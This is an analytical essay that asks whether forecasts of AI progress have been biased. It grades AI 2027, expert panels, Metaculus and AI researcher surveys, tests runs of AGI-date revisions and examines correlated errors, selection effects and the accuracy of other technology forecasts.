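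For coding ability, even the direction of the error is unclear. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the AI Futures Project originally published, which contained a mistake. The 1.04 figure is a fair test of the model, but 0.66 is the better measure for a record of public forecasts, because readers in 2025 saw the mistaken curve.

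The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. After *AI 2027* appeared, a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools had slowed down experienced programmers. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, so their new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their old one for the scenario's start. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) called the resulting grade arguably too harsh. The scenario overstated how useful AI already was, but the rate of improvement may have been close to what it predicted. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so both estimates are educated guesses.

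### How the grade changed in 2026

The estimated pace had risen by August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% and used 75% as a point estimate. At that pace, an event forecast for the start of 2027 would arrive in mid-2027.

The rise from 65% to 75% does not show that AI progress sped up, because the two assessments graded different sets of predictions. The new one left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. It also graded the speed-up of AI research separately for public and internal systems. Some of the predictions had done better, though. In the spring, Lifland considered company valuations to be about on trend, a few months after grading them at 44%. Valuations jump when companies raise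 money, so their grade depends on whether the evaluator looks just before or just after a jump.

The worst quantitative miss in August was on public attention to AI, where the scenario's forecast increase was much larger than the chosen survey showed. The AI Digest respondents also overpredicted public concern. Lifland and colleagues suspect the survey is a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier.

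A more basic problem with treating *AI 2027* as evidence of bias is that a scenario is one possible course of events and need not be its authors' median forecast. The central curve used for the coding grade reaches a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, but Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the milestone would arrive in early 2028, so the scenario would have overpredicted progress and Lifland's median would have underpredicted it. Lifland does not expect the pace to stay constant, so neither error is settled, but the 65% grade applies to the scenario and not to the forecasts of all its authors.

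### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The panel is much less bullish than the AI Digest respondents, and its median expert doesn't expect general AI until 2050.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. AI therefore reached the level experts had expected for 2030 about five years early, and the best score for 2026 will be at least 33%, more than double the forecast.

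However, the benchmark is very small. A reader pointed out that the hard section had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four models before it had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The median expert was thus forecasting about two correct answers. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. Since many models take the test and its problems change, the best published score probably includes some luck.

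Forecasters should have allowed for that, because the question asked for the best score, not typical ability. The result is still an underprediction, but the gap between the 14% forecast and the 33% result overstates how badly experts misjudged AI's programming skill. With five successes in 15, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from 12% to 62%.

The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon also soon came into doubt. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest horizon by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the experts expected it to double about every seven months.

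On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's median and came close to the other two medians, with more than seven months left. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April, so most of the expected increase came from a system that already existed but METR had not yet scored. The same thing happened with GPT-4 and the Hypermind forecasts for MMLU.

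Stronger models have appeared since, so all three medians will probably turn out too low if METR can still measure the best models accurately. It is too early to count them as underpredictions, because until the year ends, new records can show that such forecasts were too low but not that they were too high.

### Bold and cautious forecasts in the same months

Both camps forecast the 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that a central curve at the speed of *AI 2027* reaches about three working weeks, or some 120 hours. The panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours, lower by a factor of about 35. The record in May was close to the lower forecast, and it would have to double about every six weeks from then on to reach 120 hours by December.

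The most likely result is that the scenario's curve will be too high and the panel's median too low. The curve gets steeper over time, so staying on it until December requires much faster growth than being on it early in 2026 did. Its close match in February, when actual progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace, is therefore only weak evidence that the rest of the curve will be accurate.

Results from 2025 fit the same pattern less neatly. *AI 2027* overpredicted SWE-bench Verified and the overall pace of progress, while a few months later the more cautious panel underpredicted LiveCodeBench Pro. The difference in benchmarks could explain some of the contrast. The AI Digest survey gives a cleaner comparison because everyone answered the same questions. Among AI Futures Project staff who shared their results, Jonas Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas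 Larsen did worst on RE-Bench. All three expected faster progress than occurred, although the survey's median forecast for RE-Bench was slightly too low. They did better than most on Cybench, where progress was much faster than the median forecast.

Bold forecasters were not clearly less accurate overall. Vollmer came tenth, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. They were also slightly less accurate, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). This comparison doesn't show whether either group's forecasts were too high or too low.

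Revenue is an exception to the pattern. The AI Digest respondents, who were mostly bullish, forecast far too little revenue, as did Cotra, and even the *AI 2027* forecast was slightly too low. The bold forecasters therefore did not overpredict on every measure.

AI Digest has since run a second survey, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, the speed-up from AI tools and public opinion. It closed on 25 January 2026, and the forecasts can be checked at the end of the year.

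## Do repeated revisions of AGI dates reveal a bias?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but forecasters keep changing their dates, and we can test those revisions for bias. Forecasters who already know they'll name an earlier date next year should name it now, so a forecaster who uses all available information can't predict the direction of the next revision.

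The economist Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, made this idea testable. Let *F*ₜ be the expected value of some outcome, given everything the forecaster knows at time *t*. Then

expected value of (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ), given what is known at *t* = 0

because today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess is today's best guess. Past revisions are among the things the forecaster knows, so they shouldn't predict the next one either. Nordhaus checked this on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions correlated positively with earlier ones, a sign that forecasters had absorbed news too slowly.

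Suppose new evidence justifies moving a date from 2060 to 2040, but a forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each year. The dates will be 2050, 2045, 2042.5 and so on, always moving earlier. Anyone who noticed the pattern could move straight to 2040. Until the forecaster gets there, every date is later than the evidence supports, so the forecaster is underpredicting AI progress.

The sign test also works for revisions. If earlier and later moves are equally likely and independent, the chance that five moves all go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so it takes six moves in the same direction to reach significance at the 5% level.

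### Dates that move later by themselves

The date of an unscheduled event can also move because time passes and the event doesn't happen. Take a forecaster whose waiting time is exponential with a median of *m* years. After *c* years without AGI, the chance of waiting at least *s* more is

2^(−(*c* + *s*)/*m*) / 2^(−*c*/*m*) = 2^(−*s*/*m*)

which doesn't depend on *c*. The median is still *m* years ahead, so the median date moves one year later each year. With a median of 20 years, the forecaster says 2040 in 2020, 2041 in 2021 and 2050 in 2030. That makes ten moves in the same direction, which the coin-toss calculation gives a chance of about 1 in 500, and there is no bias at all.

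This doesn't contradict Nordhaus, whose principle averages over everything that could happen in a year, including the arrival of AGI. In this example, AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, which would bring the forecaster's mean date forward by about 28 years. The 96.6% chance that it doesn't arrive, and the mean date moves one year later, balances this exactly. But we only see histories in which AGI hasn't arrived, so we only see the moves to later dates.

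How fast the date should drift depends on the forecast distribution. If *F*(*t*) is the original probability of arrival by time *t*, the new median after *c* uneventful years is the time at which

*F*(*t*) = (1 + *F*(*c*)) / 2

A forecaster who had put little probability on the years that passed should barely change their median date, but one whose forecast has a long tail may have to push it back by much more than a year per year. For example, Lifland and colleagues report that in August 2026, Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of January 2030 for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His 90% date was October 2070. If January 2030 arrives with no automated coder and no other news, his new median would be around 2039, based on a lognormal curve through those two dates.

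A run of later dates is therefore weak evidence of bias, while a run of earlier dates is stronger evidence because it goes against the drift.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times. Portfolio gives these dates for an even chance of it:

| Survey | Median date | Years ahead | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | |
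| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 12 years earlier |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 5 years earlier |

All three revisions go in the same direction, which would happen one time in four if each direction were decided by a fair coin toss. The size of the change is more striking. In 2016, the median answers to one version of the question gave HLMI a 10% chance within 15 years and a 50% chance within 40. On a lognormal curve close to those answers, eight and a half years without HLMI or other surprises should move the median less than a year later. With exponential waiting times, it would have moved to about 2069. Instead it moved to 2042, roughly 20 to 27 years earlier than the passage of time alone would imply.

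But most of this came in one jump, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. A good forecaster should make a large revision after a large surprise. Only later moves can show slow updating, and so far there has been one, a five-year shift between 2023 and 2024. Moves of 12 and then 5 years would fit people who close about 58% of the remaining gap each time, which would leave another three to four years of revision. However, any two shrinking moves in the same direction fit this kind of pattern, so the next survey will be a better test.

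The two-year move between 2016 and 2022 is too small to be much evidence for or against bias, because changing how people's answers are combined can move the date by more than that. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey, recalculated the 2016 date with a different method and got 2058 instead of 2061.

The 2019 survey also interrupts the run, because its date of 2060 was two years later than the recalculated date for 2016. The difference between the two surveys wasn't statistically significant. However, most respondents in 2019 gave dates for a slightly easier milestone, machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the original definition might have produced an even later date.

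The same survey contains the only comparison of the same researchers over time. Of the 352 people who answered in 2016, 49 gave usable answers to the same question again. Their combined date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076, in a little over three years, which is far more than exponential drift would produce. With so few people, though, the change could easily be chance. In the 2019 survey, the date for an AI-written bestseller also moved earlier, from 2059 to 2034, so researchers weren't simply becoming more sceptical of AI.

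In the rest of the series, each survey had different respondents. The 2016 survey invited authors from two conferences, while the December 2024 survey drew on six publication venues and had a response rate of about 10%. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner, a representative sample would have given a date before 2042. Question wording is a smaller concern, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

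The dates for the full automation of labour have also moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2164 for the 2022 survey and 2116 for 2023, and Portfolio gives 2098 for December 2024. This supports the earlier shift in the HLMI dates, but it isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same surveys. The dates also depend heavily on the definition. In December 2024, researchers put the automation of every occupation 56 years after HLMI, a gap three times the total movement of the HLMI date since 2016. The gap is logically odd, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

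### Metaculus and the expert panel

The Metaculus community moved further than the researchers. In 2020, its median date for the first general AI system was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the forecast time to AGI, under criteria such as Metaculus's, as shrinking from 50 years to five.

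Counting moves toward earlier dates is a poor test of bias here, because a public forecast that changes every day has no natural number of moves. It might show five if sampled yearly and well over a thousand if sampled daily, many of them caused by one or two people joining or leaving. A fairer test compares the size of changes over long and short periods. If monthly revisions are uncorrelated, the variance of yearly changes should be about twelve times the variance of monthly ones. Slow updating would make that ratio larger. This test requires the full history of the question, because fifty small steps in one direction can have the same endpoints as a single jump.

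Forecast dates have also moved later, as Metaculus's date for "weakly general" AI, a less demanding milestone, did between August 2025 and July 2026. But a forecast with an exponential distribution over arrival times would have moved eleven months later over that period simply because the milestone hadn't arrived. So the later date doesn't establish that forecasters had overpredicted progress.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel doesn't yet provide a series of AGI dates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for them in spring 2026, the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' 2050 is later than the surveys' 2047 and 2042, but the definitions differ too much for this to count as a reversal. The panel's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most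 panellists must agree that it exists. The dates are also conditional on this happening before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, linear interpolation between the experts' stated dates puts their median in the late 2050s.

The panel did repeat one question, on how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average forecast rose by 0.20 levels among experts who answered both times and by 0.39 among superforecasters. This design is better than that of the researcher surveys because the people, the question and the target year stayed the same, but a single revision can't show whether forecasts repeatedly move in the same direction.

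### The AI Futures Project changes direction twice

The AI Futures Project revises its dates more often than any of the surveys. The table follows Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*:

| Revision published | Milestone | Change in his median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 to 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder or similar | To late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 |
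| August 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 to some point in 2027 |

The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which compares his median with the one he held in summer 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo confirm that the project's dates then moved later during 2025. They have moved earlier three times since. Someone who expected later dates because of the 2025 revisions would have been wrong about every revision in 2026.

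Lifland's dates show even less overall direction. His median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. By early 2026 he expected full coding automation in the early 2030s, and in August he put the slightly easier automated coder at January 2030. (The heading says "twice" only if we count his and Kokotajlo's turns separately.)

Forecasters sometimes revised their dates for reasons other than news. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model had, in large part because it assumed smaller gains from AI before coding is fully automated. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) distinguishes such model outputs from the forecasters' final judgements, which can move by less. In August, the group also decided to forecast what would happen if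 progress went as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention. Leaving out possible slowdowns can make a date earlier but not later, so part of a subsequent revision may reflect the change in question.

The April revision was closer to what Nordhaus had in mind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

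The November revision was the most dramatic. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. (At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.)

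If METR's estimate is right, people who often expect faster progress than others clearly underpredicted it this time. But METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Several other prominent forecasters sounded much more alarmed within days. Their revisions are correlated, so counting each one separately would make reactions to one report look like a trend.

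In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi thinks that many people making these revisions were correcting an earlier failure to update, because the companies had already described how fast they were moving. This is the slow updating that Nordhaus described. Zvi also worries that some people are now overreacting, which would lead to a reversal. Naam would expect a reversal too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than these forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing. Informed people therefore disagree about the direction of the next revision, as they should if the current dates are reasonable.

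### How much the runs can prove

Slow updating need not always push dates the same way. A slow forecaster would move later for a while after bad news and earlier for a while after good news. It's therefore better to count how often a move repeats the direction of the one before, which should happen half the time:

| Series | Moves | Repeats | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI surveys by AI Impacts | Earlier, earlier, earlier | 2 of 2 | 25% |
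| The same, with the 2019 survey | Later, earlier, earlier, earlier | 2 of 3 | 50% |
| Kokotajlo's medians | Later, later, earlier, earlier, earlier | 3 of 4 | 31% |

None of these results is unusual. If forecasters moved their dates in the same direction as their last revision 70% of the time, we'd need about 47 repeats or reversals to detect it reliably, and AI Impacts has produced two in eight years.

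*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it. The agreement suggests that the news since 2020 has favoured earlier dates. It is much weaker evidence on whether forecasters were slow to absorb that news, since they were all watching the same AI releases. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) also describes a shared reversal, in which forecasters moved to later dates in 2025 and earlier ones in 2026. Its author grants that a good Bayesian can't predict the direction of the next update, but still treats other people's past updates as a reason to change a forecast now. With a record this short, that could easily mean following noise.

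Even a proven run of revisions in one direction would show only that the earlier dates were wrong given the evidence of their time, not that the newer dates are closer to the truth. If HLMI arrives in 2030, all four AI Impacts medians will have been too late, and each revision will have been an improvement. If it arrives in 2070, all four will have been too early, and the 2016 median will have been the closest.

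## What remains when the records are pooled?

AGI dates have been revised too few times to reveal a bias, so the evidence has to come from forecasts whose outcomes we know. The table pools the scored records of the surveys, forecasting sites and contests. It leaves out AGI dates and forecasts for the end of 2026 because so far each could have missed in only one direction.

| Forecasters | Forecasts made | Horizon | Quantity | Items | Direction of error | Test result |
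|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | 5.5 years | Tasks AI can do | 32 | None | 10 met, 9.35 expected |
| Metaculus, date questions | Up to 2021 | Varied | AI developments | 41 | Overprediction, if any | One-sided p of 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Metaculus, yes-or-no questions | Up to 2021 | Median 77 days | AI developments | 41 | Overprediction | p = 0.05 |
| Metaculus, numerical questions | Up to 2021 | Varied | Scores, counts, prices | 16 | None | 8 fast, 8 slow |
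| Metaculus, prize tournament | Up to 2023 | 6 months to 6 years | Benchmarks, computing power, papers, economy | 69 | Under on benchmarks, over on computing power and papers | No bias when pooled; categories differ (p < 0.01) |
| Metaculus, earlier tournament | 2019–20 | Under 4 years | Mixed | 34 | None | Not significant |
| Hypermind | 2021 and 2022 | About a year | Benchmarks | 6 | Underprediction | p = 0.625 for the 2021 round |
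| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2 years | Benchmarks | 3 | Underprediction | p from 0.02 to 0.24 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 2 years | The same benchmarks | 3 | Underprediction | p from 0.24 to 0.60 |
| AI Digest respondents | End of 2024 | 1 year | Benchmarks | 5 | Slight underprediction | p = 0.375 |
| AI Digest respondents | End of 2024 | 1 year | Risk levels, revenue, public concern | 5 | Under on risk and revenue, over on concern | Too few of each |
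| AI Futures Project (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | Up to 9 months | Mixed | 15 | Overprediction | 65% of the predicted pace; no test |

Of the table's twelve rows, three lean towards overprediction, four lean towards underprediction, and five lean neither way or both ways. The table has 267 items if we count the 2022 tournament's three benchmarks once, although some Metaculus questions appear in more than one row. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. This is still a weakness with 267 items, because their errors are correlated and they provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent items would.

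### How many independent items are there?

Errors are correlated when they share a cause, and many misses may then carry the evidence of only a few. Suppose that the errors on *n* questions each have a variance of *s*², and that the average correlation between two of them is *r*. The variance of their average is

(*s*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With independent errors, it would be just *s*²/*n*. The *n* questions therefore tell us as much about bias as a smaller number of independent ones:

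effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Forty questions with an average correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 40/8.8, or about 4.5, independent ones. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the average correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, even 4,000 questions are equivalent to slightly fewer than five independent ones.

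A weak correlation between questions could largely explain one of the clearest signs of overprediction in the table, the result for the 41 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. If the questions were independent, a calibrated community would see so few developments only 2.5% of the time. On a bell curve, that puts the result 1.96 standard deviations below the expected number. If the average correlation is 0.1, which would be hard to notice in any pair of questions, the variance of the count is 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5 times as large, and the standard deviation is 2.24 times as large. The same result is then only 0.88 standard deviations below the expected number, and a calibrated community would see so few developments roughly 19% of the time.

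No one seems to have measured the average correlation for AI questions. If it is 0.05 across the whole table, the 267 items are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and if it is 0.1, to about 10. A sign test on ten independent items would usually miss even an 80:20 lean.

Adding forecasters doesn't solve this problem, because they share most of the errors. In the Metaculus prize tournament, Open Philanthropy found no relation between the accuracy of a forecast and the number of people who contributed to it. (Each question had 25 to 100 forecasters, which may already be enough to average out most individual noise.)

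### Several misses, one cause

Benchmark scores seem to provide the best evidence of bias. The table includes 13 benchmark forecasts whose direction of error we know: four from Hypermind's 2021 round, its 2022 forecast for MMLU, the superforecasters' three and the AI Digest respondents' five. Eleven of the 13 were too low. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.02, lower than for any of these contests alone. (It leaves out Hypermind's 2022 forecast for MATH, where the outcome fell inside the distribution. If the median was too high there, the p-value rises to 0.06.)

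But many of these misses may reflect a single surprise, because better language models raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together. GPT-4 alone largely explains two of the MMLU misses.

The common cause may not explain every miss. In the Metaculus tournament, the largest surprises included scores on both text and image benchmarks, and Open Philanthropy saw no obvious cause linking them. None seemed to depend on a paper released just before the deadline, as the MATH result did on Google's Minerva. If those benchmark misses had separate causes, they are better evidence of bias than the same number of misses on language tests.

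A grouped bootstrap can account for causes that forecast errors share. It resamples whole groups, such as all the forecasts that came due in the same year, rather than single forecasts, so the 2022 misses on MATH and MMLU are always drawn or left out together. If the groups differ a lot, the bias estimate varies widely from sample to sample, which shows that it is imprecise.

A bootstrap that resamples whole years needs a fair number of years. The 13 forecasts came due in only four, and in each year most forecasts were too low. Every resample would therefore lean towards underprediction, and the bootstrap would make the bias look certain.

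With so few groups, a sign-flip test works better. If there is no bias, the errors of any year could just as easily have gone the other way. The test reverses all the errors in a year together, so four years give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Only two of these are as one-sided as the actual record (all years too low, or all too high), which gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. The lowest possible p-value with *g* groups is 2/2^*g*, so we need at least six groups to get below 0.05. If we group by cause instead, counting the language results of 2022 to 2024 as one surprise and those of 2025 as another, only two groups remain and the p-value is 0.5.

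The same 13 forecasts give p-values of 0.02, 0.125 or 0.5, depending on what we count as a separate piece of evidence. Grouping by year is easy to defend because it leaves little room for choice, but it treats a boom that lasts three years as three surprises. Grouping by cause is closer to what we want, but analysts who already know the outcomes can choose groups that suit their conclusion.

### Splitting the table

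The lack of an overall lean could hide opposite biases. Sorting the records by the kind of quantity gives the following:

| Quantity | Overprediction | Underprediction |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified | Metaculus tournament, Hypermind, superforecasters, AI experts, AI Digest (slight) |
| Physical tasks | AI researchers in 2016 (with games) | None |
| Computing power | Metaculus tournament; speed of the fastest supercomputer | Computation used to train the largest AI model |
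| Economic use | Metaculus tournament (slight); company valuations in *AI 2027* | AI companies' revenue, in three sets of forecasts |
| Public attention | AI Digest; *AI 2027* | None |

Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on physical tasks and the level of public attention. Their errors on computing power and economic use were in both directions. But the evidence on physical tasks comes from one survey, and the two errors on attention cover the same period and may reflect how pollsters measure attention more than they reflect AI.

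For the most part, no one predicted these patterns before seeing the results. Levermore noticed the gap between text and robots while scoring the 2016 survey. The Metaculus tournament had its four categories from the start, but no one seems to have said in advance which way the forecasts in each would miss.

By June 2023, Open Philanthropy had suggested that AI does surprisingly well on benchmarks while attention and real-world effects lag behind. Forecasts made since then show that this was right about public attention, which did lag behind the forecasts, but wrong about revenue, which grew faster than the AI Digest respondents, Cotra and *AI 2027* expected. We can't yet tell about benchmarks, because four of the five AI Digest forecasts were too low, two of them barely, while the *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high.

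Splitting the errors by forecaster group doesn't show which group is biased. Superforecasters and Hypermind's generalists underpredicted, the AI Futures Project overpredicted, and the researchers of 2016 did neither. But when two groups answer the same question, the difference between their errors equals the difference between their forecasts, so the more cautious group always leans further towards underprediction, whatever the outcome. The same kind of gap appears between bold and cautious forecasters in every field.

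The direction of the errors shows no pattern by forecast horizon. Metaculus users expected too much progress over a few months, Hypermind forecasters too little over a year, superforecasters too little over two years, and AI researchers about the right amount over five and a half. The questions also differ by horizon, since most of the shortest forecasts were about whether a development would happen, while the one- and two-year forecasts were mostly about benchmarks. In the Metaculus tournament, Open Philanthropy found that accuracy was unrelated to horizon even after controlling for question category, but this does not rule out a bias that changes direction with the horizon.

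The records up to 2021 show overprediction or no lean, those for 2022 to 2024 show underprediction, and those for 2025 are mixed. The table's records for the middle period consist almost entirely of language benchmarks, so we can't separate the effect of the years from that of the kind of question. The arrival of ChatGPT can't explain all of the underprediction, because the Metaculus tournament also recorded underpredictions on benchmarks that came due in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

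We have looked at 16 subgroups: five kinds of quantity, about four groups of forecasters, four horizons and three periods. If forecasts were unbiased and the subgroups independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level. Dividing 0.05 by 16 gives a stricter threshold of about 0.003, which a p-value just below 0.01 does not meet. Combining the splits, for example to look at superforecasters' two-year benchmark forecasts from 2022, would give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 possible combinations. That is almost as many as there are items in the table, so some are bound to look striking.

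### Which questions and results get noticed

The table contains only forecasts that someone scored and published. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that people list forecasts that look prescient if they think long-range forecasting works, and bad failures if they think it doesn't. People could similarly select AI forecasts to show bias in either direction, citing the 1957 chess forecast for one and the Mathematical Olympiad forecasts for the other.

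Surprises also attract more attention than forecasts that were about right. This alone doesn't create a lean, but underpredictions probably have an advantage. When AI does something years early, there is a day on which it happens and people write about it. When AI fails to do something on time, the deadline passes quietly. Suppose calibrated forecasters make 1,000 forecasts, with 100 outcomes much faster than expected and 100 much slower. If people write about half of the fast ones and a sixth of the slow ones, 75% of the published surprises will be underpredictions. (These fractions are invented, but any such difference has the same effect.)

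An organiser can reduce this problem by announcing the questions in advance and publishing all the results. The Metaculus and AI Digest records come fairly close to this standard. The 2022 tournament's record is less complete, since only four of its AI questions have published scores.

How organisers choose questions can also bias forecast errors in one direction, especially on benchmarks. Researchers build benchmarks for tasks that current models fail but might soon manage. They have little reason to build them for tasks that seem hopeless, and people lose interest once scores approach the maximum. Forecasters therefore tend to be asked about a benchmark early, when progress is about to speed up.

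Imagine a benchmark on which the best score rises along an S-shaped curve, with scores of 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88% in successive years. A forecaster always expects next year's gain to equal last year's:

| Current score | Forecast for next year | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 12% | +4 |
| 12% | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| 27% | 42% | 50% | +8 |
| 50% | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 73% | 96% | 88% | −8 |

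These errors go both ways over the benchmark's life. But a contest that picks benchmarks with low scores will mostly record underpredictions. The AI Digest survey fits this pattern. Of the four benchmarks scored in per cent, only SWE-bench Verified started above 50%, and it was the only one on which the median respondent forecast too high a score. One benchmark is weak support, but the mechanism is plausible enough that I wouldn't treat underprediction on new benchmarks as evidence about AI forecasts in general.

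Yes-or-no questions have the opposite problem. People usually ask "Will this happen by December?" after someone has suggested that it might, and many of the suggested events never happen. A forecaster who takes each suggestion seriously will expect too many developments. This could explain how the same community underpredicted benchmarks and overpredicted developments without a consistent view of the pace of AI.

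### Forecasts of other technologies

The largest collections of forecasts suggest that forecasters do not usually expect too much or too little of new technology. If they did, we should expect the same of AI forecasts until the evidence showed otherwise.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that the 300 technology forecasts in their sample were as likely to be too late as too early. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was within 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but the data didn't show why.

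Mullins, a co-author of the study, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000 and could check 435 of them. The forecasts covered technology, population, energy, the economy and other subjects. Mullins again found no overall tendency to be early or late.

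That conclusion comes only from forecasts of events that happened, which were 236 of the 423 forecasts left after Mullins removed outliers. On average, the events came about a year sooner than forecast. For the 19 of these forecasts that came from asking experts, the events came about six years sooner, which, taken at face value, would be statistically significant underprediction (*t* = 2.6). But about 40 other expert forecasts had not come true, so this is the surprisingly-early bias again. Almost all the expert forecasts also came from a single 1964 report.

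Even the one-year average is sensitive to outliers. Mullins removed twelve forecasts that were wrong by more than 23 years. If the predicted events all came late, as the description of the outliers suggests, putting those forecasts back would eliminate the lean towards underprediction.

Military forecasts appear more accurate, but we can't use them to measure bias. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 statements from the 1990s about technology in 2020, taken from sources that included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested prototype, and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

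A technology counted as a success whether it appeared in 2001 or 2018. Apart from a few statements that something would *not* exist, a forecast could therefore fail only by predicting too much. Kott and Perconti also turned "X may be possible if research succeeds" into "X will be available", which makes cautious forecasters look bolder than they were. Since they finished scoring by 2018, any technologies that arrived in the remaining two years would have raised the score.

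Their results do show a difference between kinds of technology. Statements about sensing, communication and cyber warfare scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The gap is significant whether half-correct statements count as successes (p = 0.004) or failures (p = 0.035).

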